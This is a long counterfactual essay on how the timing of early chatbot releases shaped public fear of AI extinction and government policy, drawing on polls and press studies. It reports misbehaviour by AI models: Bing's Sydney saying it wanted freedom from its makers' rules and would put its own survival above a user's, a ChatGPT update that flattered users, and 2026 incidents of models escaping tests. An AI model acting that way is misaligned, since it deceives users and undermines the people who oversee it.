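There could still have been a race. Microsoft, OpenAI's investor, sold workplace software and had only a minor search engine, so it had much less to lose from chatbots than Google. It would have wanted OpenAI's technology in Bing whoever launched first, and a popular chatbot from Google would have given OpenAI a reason to hurry. In the fire alarm example, Google would now be Ana and OpenAI would be Ben. The race might have been somewhat slower, and the case for the pause letter, which cited an out-of-control race between laboratories,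 might have been weaker for a while.

An unpopular Google chatbot would probably not have deterred OpenAI from releasing its own either. On 15 November 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, released Galactica, a language model for scientists that could write encyclopedia articles and summarise research. Critics showed that it produced fluent nonsense with invented references, and Meta took the public demo down after three days. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two weeks later.

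If the public had been arguing about Google's chatbot, Geoffrey Hinton would have been working for the company under scrutiny, and his resignation would have looked like a judgment on its product. Journalists could have connected it to two earlier departures. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, said Google had fired her after a dispute about a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied firing her. It dismissed Lemoine in 2022. A third departure might have made even bigger news, but it might also have drawn attention away from Hinton's warning and toward how Google treats its critics.

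Google's own leaders could have raised the subject too. In the interview where he mentioned Sparrow, Hassabis said AI was "on the cusp" of being able to do significant damage to humanity. With DeepMind's parent company at the centre of attention, more people might have asked him what he meant.

### The chatbots that caused no surge

A Google chatbot had already made world news, which gives some evidence of how the public would have received one. In June 2022 Lemoine published conversations with LaMDA and said that it could think and feel like a young child. Experts were scornful. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the idea "Nonsense on Stilts", and a DeepMind researcher joked about it (Fortune, 2022). Google put Lemoine on leave and then fired him for breaking its security policies. When a reporter asked Pichai about the affair that September, he said that there was still "a long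 way to go" (Fortune, 2022).

Lemoine next complained publicly that LaMDA discriminated by race and religion, according to another article in Fortune (2022). The argument moved from sentience to bias, then faded over the following months without turning to extinction. This is decent evidence that an eerie chatbot and an alarmed insider at a famous company were not enough to make people fear catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about what a release would have done, because most people could only read Lemoine's transcripts and could not test LaMDA themselves. Lemoine had also asked them to think about its feelings rather than its dangers.

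Other companies opened chatbots to the public before ChatGPT, with much smaller effects. Meta, for example, released BlenderBot 3, a general chatbot, to adults in the United States in August 2022. The table compares these cases with ChatGPT.

| System | Public access in 2022 | What people mostly discussed |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | A limited trial with set topics | Whether it was sentient |
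| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | Free to adults in the United States from August | Insults to Meta's chief executive and false claims about the 2020 election |
| Character's chatbots | Free from September | Role-play with famous or invented characters |
| Galactica (Meta) | Free for three days in November | Invented science |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Free from 30 November | Homework, office work, computer code and the future of search |

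A free, open chat interface cannot have been enough by itself, since BlenderBot 3 and Character's software both had one. But it may have been necessary. OpenAI's GPT-3 had been available to programmers since 2020 without attracting nearly as much attention as ChatGPT, and LaMDA made news only because of Lemoine.

The company's fame doesn't explain the difference either. Meta had billions of users, while most people had never heard of OpenAI. If anything, fame was a disadvantage, because Meta had a reputation to protect and gave up on Galactica almost at once. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running while people published its mistakes. The choice of company mattered mainly because some would tolerate more embarrassment than others. Nemade makes the same point about Google.

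The remaining explanation is quality, especially usefulness. BlenderBot 3 could amuse people for a few minutes, and Galactica was meant for scientists. ChatGPT could draft a letter, explain a piece of code and suggest a recipe in the same sitting, so people went back to it and showed it to their colleagues. Character is the most informative comparison with ChatGPT, because some of LaMDA's creators built its software and opened it to everyone. It found enthusiastic users but did not set off a worldwide argument about AI. Still, these are only a handful of cases, and they differ in several ways. Galactica lasted three days, BlenderBot 3 was available in one country, and Character was selling entertainment.

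If usefulness made the difference, much depends on whether LaMDA in 2022 was as useful as ChatGPT, and accounts differ. Suleyman found it "just incredible", and TheWrap called it more capable than ChatGPT. The novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a writing tool based on LaMDA, told O'Brien that it impressed at first and then disappointed in "a million little ways". Other writers in the same trial got dull, clichéd sentences from it, though O'Brien notes that ChatGPT wasn't good at writing fiction either. LaMDA-based tools also sometimes suggested restaurants that did not exist. Google had trained LaMDA mainly to converse, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to follow instructions, which is most of what people wanted from it. So a publicly released LaMDA might have done little better than BlenderBot 3.

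### The three outcomes

General attention to AI would probably have surged at about the same time. LaMDA would have caused the surge a couple of months early if people had found it useful enough, and otherwise ChatGPT would still have caused it when it did. The timing would have changed much only if OpenAI had then released nothing. OpenAI released ChatGPT despite Galactica's failure, which suggests that a disappointing launch by Google would not have deterred it.

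Attention to catastrophic AI risk depended less on which company launched first. GPT-4, the pause letter and the scientists' warnings all came months after ChatGPT, and a Google launch in September 2022 would have left their main causes in place. Fear might have spread a little more slowly if Google's caution had made the race look less reckless. Nothing in the Lemoine affair suggests that a Google chatbot would have spread it faster.

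Government action is harder to judge because Google was already in trouble with governments. The United States had sued it in 2020 over its dominance of search, and news publishers had long accused it of profiting from their work. A chatbot that answered questions from publishers' articles without sending readers to them would have made that dispute worse, so ministers and regulators might have spent the first half of 2023 on competition and copyright. But the British government wanted to lead on catastrophic risk, and would have had even more reason to do so with Google's main AI laboratory in London. A summit in late 2023 still looks more likely than not, provided that GPT-4 and the warnings came when they did.

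## If ChatGPT had been released a year later

At the start of November 2022, OpenAI had no plan to release ChatGPT that month. Its staff had worked all year on GPT-4, which was nearly ready, and it planned to launch the model in early 2023 with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Kevin Roose of The New York Times learned this from three people who knew OpenAI's inner workings, and his column is reproduced in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023). In mid-November, an executive told employees to release a chatbot within two weeks, using an older model called GPT-3.5. They used one that OpenAI had built but never released, and it went live thirteen days later.

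If OpenAI had kept to its plan, it would have released a chatbot based on GPT-4 a few months after ChatGPT's actual release date. Much more than one decision would have had to change for the public to go a year without a popular chatbot.

### How close the launch came to slipping

Roose's sources gave two reasons for the change of plan. Some executives feared that a rival would upstage GPT-4 by releasing a chatbot first, and they thought feedback on an old model would help them improve the new one. Writing in The Atlantic a year later, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel identified the rival as Anthropic, which OpenAI had heard rumours was working on a chatbot. Their article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023). The two accounts are consistent, but both rely on anonymous insiders, some of whom may be the same people.

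OpenAI also had its own reason to release a general chatbot. According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a history of the product by the man who runs it, ChatGPT grew out of a hackathon. Volunteers spent a couple of months on narrower tools, such as a bot for meetings, but testers kept trying to use each one for other tasks. The volunteers concluded that they had to release something open-ended. So OpenAI would probably have released a general chatbot eventually, even if nobody there had heard of Anthropic's.

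The launch remained in doubt until the last evening. On a podcast from OpenAI (2025), Mark Chen, its chief research officer, recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, had put ten hard questions to the model the night before and got acceptable answers to about five. Turley said another question was whether two more weeks would produce a better model. The holidays were coming, and the host, Andrew Mayne, who worked at OpenAI at the time, remembered that anything that missed a certain point in November tended to wait until February. Turley thought the company was more flexible than that. Even so, if OpenAI had delayed the launch, February 2023 would have been a much more natural date than November 2023, and by February the approach of GPT-4 might have made releasing ChatGPT pointless.

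OpenAI could release ChatGPT in a hurry because it expected little of it. Liam Fedus, a scientist at OpenAI, says in Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that managers told staff not to call it a product launch. Several weeks later, at the Christmas party, the chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the excitement would die down. OpenAI soon ran out of processors and database connections. If its managers had foreseen 30 million users within two months, they would have needed many more computers and probably a longer argument about safety, which could easily have delayed the launch.

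### The chatbot that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had about 50 employees when it finished training Claude in the summer of 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had never seen such a powerful system. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Amodei kept Claude in-house for further testing because he did not want to start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Ben Mann, another of Anthropic's founders, has given the same reason. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after Anthropic finished training Claude.

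Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". NDTV quotes him as saying in February 2026 that "probably the world gained a few months", and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI as a result.

If Hao's reporting is right, news of Claude, which Anthropic had withheld to avoid a race, helped to start one. As a rough estimate, if Anthropic had released Claude as soon as it was ready and the public had taken to it, the race might have begun around August 2022. It began on 30 November, so withholding Claude delayed it by about three months, much as Amodei says. But if Anthropic had never built a chatbot, OpenAI might have kept to its plan, and the race would have begun in early 2023. On these assumptions, building Claude brought the race forward by about as much as withholding it delayed the race.

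Amodei compares his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners would both do better by staying silent but each has a reason to betray the other. OpenAI's managers had heard that Claude existed, but they may not have known that Anthropic planned to hold it back. A public promise not to release first might have calmed them. But Anthropic would also have been telling the world that a small company had a chatbot too powerful to release, which could itself have started a race.

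### Who else could have released one

By November 2022 several companies had a chatbot, or the makings of one, that might have filled the gap.

| Chatbot | State in November 2022 | Actual release | Main obstacle without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's chatbots | Already open to everyone | September 2022 | People used them for entertainment |
| Bing (Microsoft) | In development | February 2023, with a waiting list | Fear of another Tay |
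| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Trained, and in testing | March 2023, for paying users | Testing could have overrun |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Working but withheld | March 2023 for approved customers, July for the public | Anthropic did not want to go first |
| Bard (Google) | LaMDA in a restricted trial | March 2023 in the United States and Britain | Google's caution about its reputation and search business |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | Underlying models existed | March 2023 by invitation, August for the public | Chinese regulators had to approve it |

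GPT-4 is the strongest candidate to have taken ChatGPT's place because OpenAI had scheduled it before anyone decided to release ChatGPT. Roose described the plan on 3 February 2023, almost six weeks before GPT-4 came out, so its release could not have influenced what his sources remembered. The model had finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI would have held it back for a year only if it had found a serious problem.

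Microsoft's work on Bing had also begun earlier. Jordi Ribas, a senior manager on Bing, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft the previous summer. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India since late 2020, and by November 2022 at least one user there was complaining on a company forum that the chatbot was rude. ChatGPT's success surely made Microsoft bolder and may have brought the Bing launch forward by a few months. But Microsoft already had the model and had little to lose in search by using it.

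Claude and Bard are weaker substitutes for ChatGPT, because Anthropic and Google were both waiting for another company to move first. Amodei told his interviewer that Anthropic felt free to release Claude once the race had started, so Claude could not have replaced ChatGPT unless another company had started it. Google was also reacting when it declared a "code red" and, as Roose reported, fast-tracked many of its AI products to catch up. It rushed the announcement of Bard so much that the first advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Without ChatGPT there would have been no code red in December, though Bing or GPT-4 could have caused one in the spring. Even by Sundar Pichai's longer estimate, Google was about nine months from a launch of its own, which would have come in the late summer of 2023.

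A start-up could also have released a similar chatbot. Programmers could already pay to use GPT-3.5, and Mayne recalled on OpenAI's podcast that on the company's tests ChatGPT looked like "the same thing" with a new interface. But Altman said an average conversation cost OpenAI a few cents, which Roose thought probably came to millions of dollars a week. A start-up without a rich backer could not have offered free use on that scale, and a chatbot that people had to pay for from the first day would have spread more slowly.

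The cost soon began to fall. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of language models, and within about a week somebody had leaked them online. By the middle of March hobbyists were running a small one on a laptop, and a team at Stanford had turned it into a passable chatbot for less than $600. None of this was as good as ChatGPT, but from then on the public would have gone without chatbots only if thousands of people had chosen not to release one.

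These companies did not make their decisions independently. Anthropic and Google were inclined to wait for another company to move first, and Microsoft depended on OpenAI's model. The chance that all four would have stayed quiet through 2023 therefore can't be calculated as if each had made a separate decision with even odds, which would give one in sixteen. A silent 2023 was unlikely mainly because OpenAI had a finished model, a launch plan and an eager partner. If OpenAI had become too cautious to launch, a long silence would have been much more plausible.

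Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive until August 2026 (Huxiu, *哈萨比斯退场，前LLM时代最后一幕*, 2026), told the video journalist Cleo Abram that April that the leading laboratories had "fairly equivalent systems at the time" (transcribed by Cockatoo). None of them expected a chatbot to go viral, he said, because people who build such a system are very aware of its flaws. *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！* (Jay, 2026) reports an engineer's recollection that Google's Jeff Dean once described an internal chatbot that predated ChatGPT. By this account, Dean's team had thought people would be better off just using Google Search.

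Hassabis would naturally like to think that DeepMind was not behind, and Bard's poor start suggests that Google was further from a useful product than from a capable model. His remark still supports a short gap, because companies can fix a product much faster than they can train a new model. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* observes that rivals now match each other's breakthroughs within months. This is weaker evidence, because rivals now have enormous investment and know that people want chatbots, and they had neither advantage in 2022.

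### A few months late

If OpenAI had shelved ChatGPT in November 2022 and kept to its earlier plan, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 would have reached the public in February and March 2023, or a little later without competition from ChatGPT to hurry Microsoft. General attention to AI would have surged perhaps two to four months later than it did.

Attention to catastrophic risk might have been delayed less, since the pause letter used GPT-4 as its threshold and GPT-4 would have come out roughly on time. But readers of the real letter had been using ChatGPT for almost four months. If the letter had appeared only a week after the public got its first good chatbot, the organisers would have had to explain what they wanted to pause. They might have waited until early summer, or published on time and received less coverage.

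It is then a close call whether a government would still have held a summit on catastrophic risk by the end of 2023. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the actual summit in early June and held it in early November. A three-month delay would put the announcement in September and the summit in February 2024, although a determined government could have made up some of the time. Missing the end of 2023 by a few weeks would have made little difference, because Sunak would still have been in office and an American executive order signed in early 2024 would have had almost a year to take effect.

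### Meeting a stronger model first

For no popular chatbot to appear until late 2023, something would have had to stop every company at once. GPT-4's testers might have found something so alarming that OpenAI, Microsoft and their rivals agreed to wait, or a court might have ruled that companies could not train models on copyrighted text. Either event would itself have been major news about AI, making it hard to isolate the effect of the delay. This scenario therefore breaks the rule of minimal rewrite, but it shows how much depended on timing.

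With a year's delay, the public's first chatbot would have been at least as good as GPT-4. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates in a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth. A later reanalysis put GPT-4 a good deal lower, but the gap between the models was still wide. In reality, people first used a chatbot that made silly mistakes and later one that made fewer. Those who expect a delay would have caused a sharper shock point out that people would have learned on the same day that such systems existed and that one could pass for a junior lawyer.

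Most people might not have noticed the difference between GPT-4 and the model behind the original ChatGPT. If Mayne is right that the original model was hardly better than one that had been on sale for months, the public in 2022 was reacting more to the chance to talk to a computer than to a jump in its ability. Someone who wants a recipe or a letter to a landlord gets much the same from either model. GPT-4 also cost more to run, and OpenAI at first offered it only to people who paid $20 a month, so its first audience could have been smaller. The extra shock would probably have been greatest among specialists, who knew which questions would reveal the improvement.

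Others have argued that gradual releases are better than a shock. Hassabis told Abram that it is probably better for society to try AI in incremental steps than to suddenly face a machine with all of a person's abilities. He added that no company can fully understand its own system until millions of people have tried it. Chen made a similar case on OpenAI's podcast, arguing that there is no obvious day to launch a model because people disagree about how capable it must be to be useful, and that a company that releases early and often can withdraw whatever goes wrong.

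Chen's own example shows both a benefit and a drawback of gradual release. In 2025 an update made ChatGPT absurdly flattering, and Mayne joked that it credited him with an IQ of 190. A small share of heavy users noticed, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so gradual release seems to have worked as intended. But the company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and people like praise, so contact with the public had also helped cause the fault.

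Schools are a better argument for releasing models in small steps. New York City's schools banned ChatGPT in January 2023, and in May their chancellor dropped the ban and said it had been a hasty reaction. Teachers had a few months to learn what a chatbot could do before stronger models became widely available to pupils. If there had been a single, later release, they would have had to learn it all at once.

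The argument for adaptation is weaker for catastrophic risk, because people who get used to something may also stop worrying about it. Someone who sees a new model every few months may find each one only slightly better than the last and never feel alarmed. So a late, strong release might have produced more fear and a less competent response, since the fear would have been new to almost everyone, including the officials who had to act on it.

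Hassabis would have preferred a much longer delay. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that if he'd had his way, the laboratories would have left AI "in the lab for longer" and used it for science, perhaps to cure cancer, as quoted in The Times of India's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT 'launch' in November 2022*. When Abram asked him about the remark in *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*, he described an international collaboration like CERN, the particle physics laboratory, in which scientists would understand each step before taking the next. This approach might have taken a decade or two longer.

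Hassabis was already urging caution a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, when he told a reporter that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", as Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. But DeepMind could not have brought about such a world alone, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would have had to wait as well, and their investors would have had to accept the delay. The public would also have missed the small steps that Hassabis now finds useful, unless the scientists had shared their unfinished work.

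### The political calendar

If ChatGPT had been released in November 2023 and governments had reacted as quickly as they actually did, the British summit would have taken place in November 2024, the American executive order would have come at the end of October 2024, and the European agreement on general-purpose AI models would have followed in December 2024. By then, voters had replaced, or were about to replace, many of the politicians responsible for these measures.

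Governments were already working on AI policy before ChatGPT. Most of that work dealt with discrimination, privacy and competition with China, and they had hardly begun to make policy on catastrophic risks. Hao told Hendrix that policymakers were "barely thinking about" OpenAI at the time, which is a fair description of the company's standing.

Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 included a sentence promising to take the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence seriously, but little followed from it. Even in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, ministers proposed to leave AI to existing regulators without a new law. Policy then changed quickly. In April the government announced a £100 million taskforce on the new models. In late May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and two weeks later he announced the summit on a visit to Washington. He held it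 because he and a small group of advisers wanted it, not because a treaty or law required it. They persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, to sign a declaration that mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

A year's delay would have put the summit announcement in early June 2024. Sunak had called a general election on 22 May and lost it on 4 July, so he would have been campaigning, under conventions that discourage new government initiatives. To hold a summit, he would have had to organise it in about half the time it actually took, or delay the election, which the law allowed until January 2025, and hold the summit in the last months of a failing government.

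His successor, Keir Starmer, had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It is hard to know whether his party would have made or kept that promise in this scenario, because it wrote the promise after a year and a half of argument about chatbots and did not quickly turn it into law. France might have hosted a meeting instead, but the follow-up summit it did host, in Paris in February 2025, gave far more attention to investment and opportunity than to catastrophe. Some government would probably have convened a summit on AI by the end of 2025. A summit devoted to catastrophic risk looks much less likely, and so does the institute for testing AI models that Sunak's taskforce became.

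President Joe Biden's order of 30 October 2023 grew partly out of work that began before ChatGPT. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", mostly about discrimination and privacy, in October 2022, and a federal standards agency was finishing a voluntary guide to managing AI risks that Congress had requested two years earlier. Hao told Hendrix that the order had good ideas about fairness and testing, but that somebody had "stapled" on measures driven by fear of extinction. She blamed the companies' influence, and others would also blame policy advisers supported by safety funders. Her description suggests that the White House could have written the fairness and testing measures without ChatGPT, but that the extinction measures resulted from the events of 2023.

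Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work. He told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI while at Camp David and had grown more worried afterwards. The film would have come out that summer even without ChatGPT, but it probably would not have led to an executive order if Biden had not already been dealing with AI.

Biden could legally have signed his AI order a year later, in late October 2024, even with an election a week away, but it would have achieved little. The real order gave officials 90 days to start requiring companies to report on their largest models. Counted from 30 October 2024, that deadline would have fallen on 28 January 2025, eight days after Donald Trump took office. Trump revoked the real order on his first day. By then officials had had almost fifteen months to carry it out, and had set up an institute to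 test AI models. With a year's delay, they would have had less than three months.

Work on AI rules was furthest along in the European Union. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or scoring borrowers. General-purpose models have no single use, so the proposal left a gap, which governments soon noticed. France proposed duties for such systems in the spring of 2022. National ambassadors approved a text that covered them on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT's release, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. So the EU was going to have some rule about general-purpose AI, though this version left most of the detail for later.

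The stricter rules came in 2023. In June the European Parliament, where Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache led the negotiations, added duties for the makers of large models. The final agreement in December created a class of models with "systemic risk", whose makers must test them, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. In November, France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace binding rules on models with a code of conduct. They nearly succeeded even after a year of public attention, and would probably have won without it.

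ChatGPT would have come out on 30 November 2023, a week before the last round of those talks. To cover it in the law, negotiators would have had to improvise rules by about February for a product they had barely used, because the Parliament held its final sittings in April before the elections of June 2024. More likely they would have passed the law as it stood and left powerful models to their successors. The new Commission took office in December 2024, promising to cut regulation and make European companies more competitive.

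## Whether chatbots alone would have raised fear of extinction

ChatGPT had tens of millions of users by the end of January 2023, before the pause letter and the extinction statement came out. If a popular chatbot was enough to make people fear extinction, that fear should have grown before those warnings appeared, but hardly anyone was measuring it at the time. Most of the available surveys and press studies compare a period around ChatGPT's launch with a period after the pause letter, so they can't separate the effect of the product from the effect of the warnings.

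How many people seem to fear extinction from AI also depends on how they are asked. About half of Americans say they are worried when pollsters ask whether AI could end humanity, but far fewer mention AI when researchers ask an open-ended question about what could end humanity. The open-ended question is a better guide to what was already on people's minds, because people can form an answer to the question about AI on the spot.

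### Naming AI unprompted

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of threats to humanity's survival, has asked American adults to list three events they think could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts respondents as aware of the risk from AI if they list AI, robots or computers, but not if they only write "technology". Each round covers about 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

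| Round | Named AI | Margin of error | Main events since the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 points | First round, just after ChatGPT's release |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 points | Bing's chatbot, GPT-4, the pause letter |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 points | Hinton's warning, the extinction statement, the British summit |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 points | Much more capable models |
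| 2026 | 34% | ±5 points | Incidents in which AI models got out of tests |

The margins are the usual 95 percent ones for a random sample of 300. The first rise, from about 21 people naming AI to about 36, is only just distinguishable from chance. If opinion had not changed, two samples would still differ by that much about 4 percent of the time. They would differ by as much as the rise from 12 to 15 percent 28 percent of the time, so there may have been no real rise then. The two later rises are much clearer, with a probability of less than 1 percent each if opinion had not changed.

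Even the first rise is a little less certain than this suggests. In its report on the April 2023 round, the Existential Risk Observatory gives the shares as 6.9 and 12.3 percent, a 78 percent increase, and says that 350 Americans took part. But its December 2022 study surveyed 500 people, some of them Dutch, and does not make clear how many Americans the 6.9 percent is based on. If there were 250, the rise would be about as statistically significant as before, but if there were only 150, it would fail the usual significance test.

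The April 2023 round came after ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot, GPT-4 and the pause letter, but before Hinton left Google, so neither his warning nor the extinction statement can have caused the first rise. The Observatory suggested that news coverage of ChatGPT caused it. It may have, but by April the pause letter was also in the news, and its signatories asked outright whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. ChatGPT was already out when the Observatory ran its December round, so the starting figure of 7 percent includes any effect the chatbot had in its first weeks.

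The next interval, from April 2023 to April 2024, is harder to reconcile with the scientists view. In that year Hinton gave his warning, hundreds of academics signed the extinction statement and a government held a summit. If eminent scientists put extinction on the public's mind, the share should have jumped. It rose by three points, and allowing for sampling error, the true change could have been anything from a fall of two or three points to a rise of eight or nine. The Observatory ran no round in between, so it would have missed a sharp rise in awareness in June 2023 that faded by the following spring. Even so, the warnings do not seem to have had a lasting effect on most people, though they may have influenced ministers and editors more.

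The same survey offers evidence against crediting ChatGPT alone with raising fear of extinction. In every group that the Observatory questioned in April 2023, at least 80 percent of people knew of ChatGPT, but only about 12 percent of the whole sample named AI as a possible cause of extinction. Most people who had heard of ChatGPT either did not connect it with extinction or thought of three likelier causes first.

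That last qualification is the main objection to the Observatory's question. In the comments on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a reader pointed out that someone could know the arguments about AI and still rank nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic above it. The author replied that asking for a probability instead was worse, because many people would give a number, sometimes a high one, without seeing any danger from AI. The author does not think the 24 percent means much by itself, partly because some respondents contradict themselves or answer flippantly. The author trusts the trend more.

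The sample may also distort the trend. A commenter on the December 2022 study warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. A mostly liberal sample would therefore exaggerate the recent national rise. It should distort the 2023 figures less, because the two groups were then about equally worried.

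### Asked directly

In late January 2023, 55 percent of Americans polled by Monmouth University (2023) were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the human race's existence. The poll took place before the release of Bing's chatbot and GPT-4, and almost two months before the pause letter. It is the best evidence that many people were ready to worry about extinction before any of the famous warnings of 2023.

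But many people were already worried long before ChatGPT. When Monmouth University asked the same question in 2015, 44 percent were worried, including 16 percent very worried. No popular chatbot existed then, although several famous people had recently warned about AI. The rise of 11 points is too big to be chance, but without a poll from 2022, nobody can tell how much of it came after ChatGPT. Worry might have climbed steadily over the eight years, or dropped after 2015 and recovered in the two months after ChatGPT's release.

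Monmouth's polling suggests that fear for humanity's existence grew for some reason other than general gloom about AI. It was the only fear that had grown since 2015, while views of AI's effect on daily life had hardly changed. In 2023, 73 percent thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, and 56 percent thought they would harm the quality of life. If ChatGPT had changed opinion by showing people what AI could do to their work, the answers about jobs should have changed first.

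The chatbot had also reached fewer people than its fame suggests. Stein-Perlman (2023) reports in *The public supports regulating AI for safety* that 60 percent of Monmouth's respondents had heard of products such as ChatGPT that could hold a conversation and write essays. AI Impacts, a research group that lists such polls, says Monmouth interviewed 805 people by phone. It also lists a YouGov survey of 1,000 people, conducted the same week, in which 36 percent thought AI that writes text was bad for society and 13 percent thought it was good. In the same survey, 46 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 14 percent expected an increase. So the public was already wary of the new chatbots in January, for reasons unrelated to extinction.

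Polls that asked directly about extinction showed no obvious jump in concern after the pause letter. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. The total of 46 percent was lower than Monmouth's figure for January, but "would cause the end" sounds more drastic than Monmouth's "could one day pose a risk", so this is not good evidence of a fall. At least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people in the YouGov poll. On 14 April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 Americans and found that few picked AI as the likeliest threat to humanity's survival. These results fit the Observatory's low figure for the same month, since people can say they are worried about AI when a pollster asks and still worry more about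 other things.

### What the press wrote

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published between six months before ChatGPT's launch and six months after it. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, of which eight were American, five British and five Indian. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

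To find out what the articles were about, the researchers used software that matches a sentence to a standard situation, or "frame", and labels the role each part plays in it. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for instance, it identifies a warning, the artists as the people giving it, and the images as its subject. The software labelled 49,120 sentences. The share of articles with at least one frame about danger rose from 38 to 45 percent, and warnings became about three times as common relative to other frames.

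Two of the researchers then read 200 sentences about danger from each half of the year. One judged that 35 percent of the sentences from before ChatGPT presented AI as the source of the danger, compared with 64 percent of those from after. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. The press had become more alarmed about AI, but mostly about fraud, cheating, lost jobs and vaguely described dangers. Among the sentences that treated AI as dangerous, the share about a threat to humanity's existence fell from about a third to about a quarter.

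Extinction was still in the news much more than before. Uses of danger frames increased about ninefold, and the share of danger sentences that concerned humanity's existence rose from roughly 11 to 17 percent, so the number of such sentences probably grew more than tenfold. Articles about AI raised many other worries too, but an ordinary news reader would have come across extinction far more often than a year earlier. This evidence suggests that a popular chatbot could raise fear of extinction just by increasing coverage of AI, even if nobody's arguments changed.

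The six months after the launch ended on 31 May 2023, so they include the pause letter, Hinton's warning and the first day of coverage of the extinction statement. The study does not separate the winter from the spring. If anything, this makes the results weaker evidence for the chatbot's effect. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, made up about 1.9 percent of the total in both halves of the year, with 15 before the launch and 100 after it. The share only held steady despite three famous warnings in the second half, so without them it might well have fallen as newspapers ran more stories about homework and office software. The comparison is rough, because 15 articles is a small number and the earlier half includes the Lemoine affair, which would have prompted some of them.

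In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces focused on AI. Three readers sorted them by main argument. Thirty-one were about short-term risks such as racial bias in facial recognition, 11 were about long-term or hypothetical risks including extinction, and 32 were not about risk. The number of pieces rose from January 2023, with those on short-term risk increasing most and those on long-term risk rising more modestly.

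The Swedish numbers are small, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces. No politician or academic computer scientist wrote any of them. One of the study's authors had co-written an article whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", though other members of the team classified it.

Still, ChatGPT set off a public quarrel about extinction in at least one country, Sweden, more than a month before the pause letter. On 18 February 2023, *Göteborgs-Posten* published an article that accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, arguing that ChatGPT was only a small step from a system that could threaten humanity. The same newspaper published the article about scaremongering six days later. But Sweden was an unusually likely place for such a quarrel. Bruinsma and colleagues mention two Swedish professors who were prominent in the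 debate, Olle Häggström and Max Tegmark, and Tegmark initiated the pause letter.

### What Sydney added

In the same weeks, Bing's chatbot became the first widely reported example of an AI that seemed to wish people harm. In mid-February 2023 Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, its code name at Microsoft, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. It also said it wanted to be free of its makers' rules. It told a German student who had published its secret instructions that it would probably put its own survival above his. Within days Microsoft limited conversations to five questions, which mostly stopped the outbursts.

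Sydney's replies looked malicious, which ChatGPT's mistakes had not. People trying to explain why an AI might turn on its makers could now point to a transcript. Sydney is therefore a good candidate for what led people from using a helpful chatbot to fearing catastrophe. The timing is consistent with this, because the pause letter came out five weeks later.

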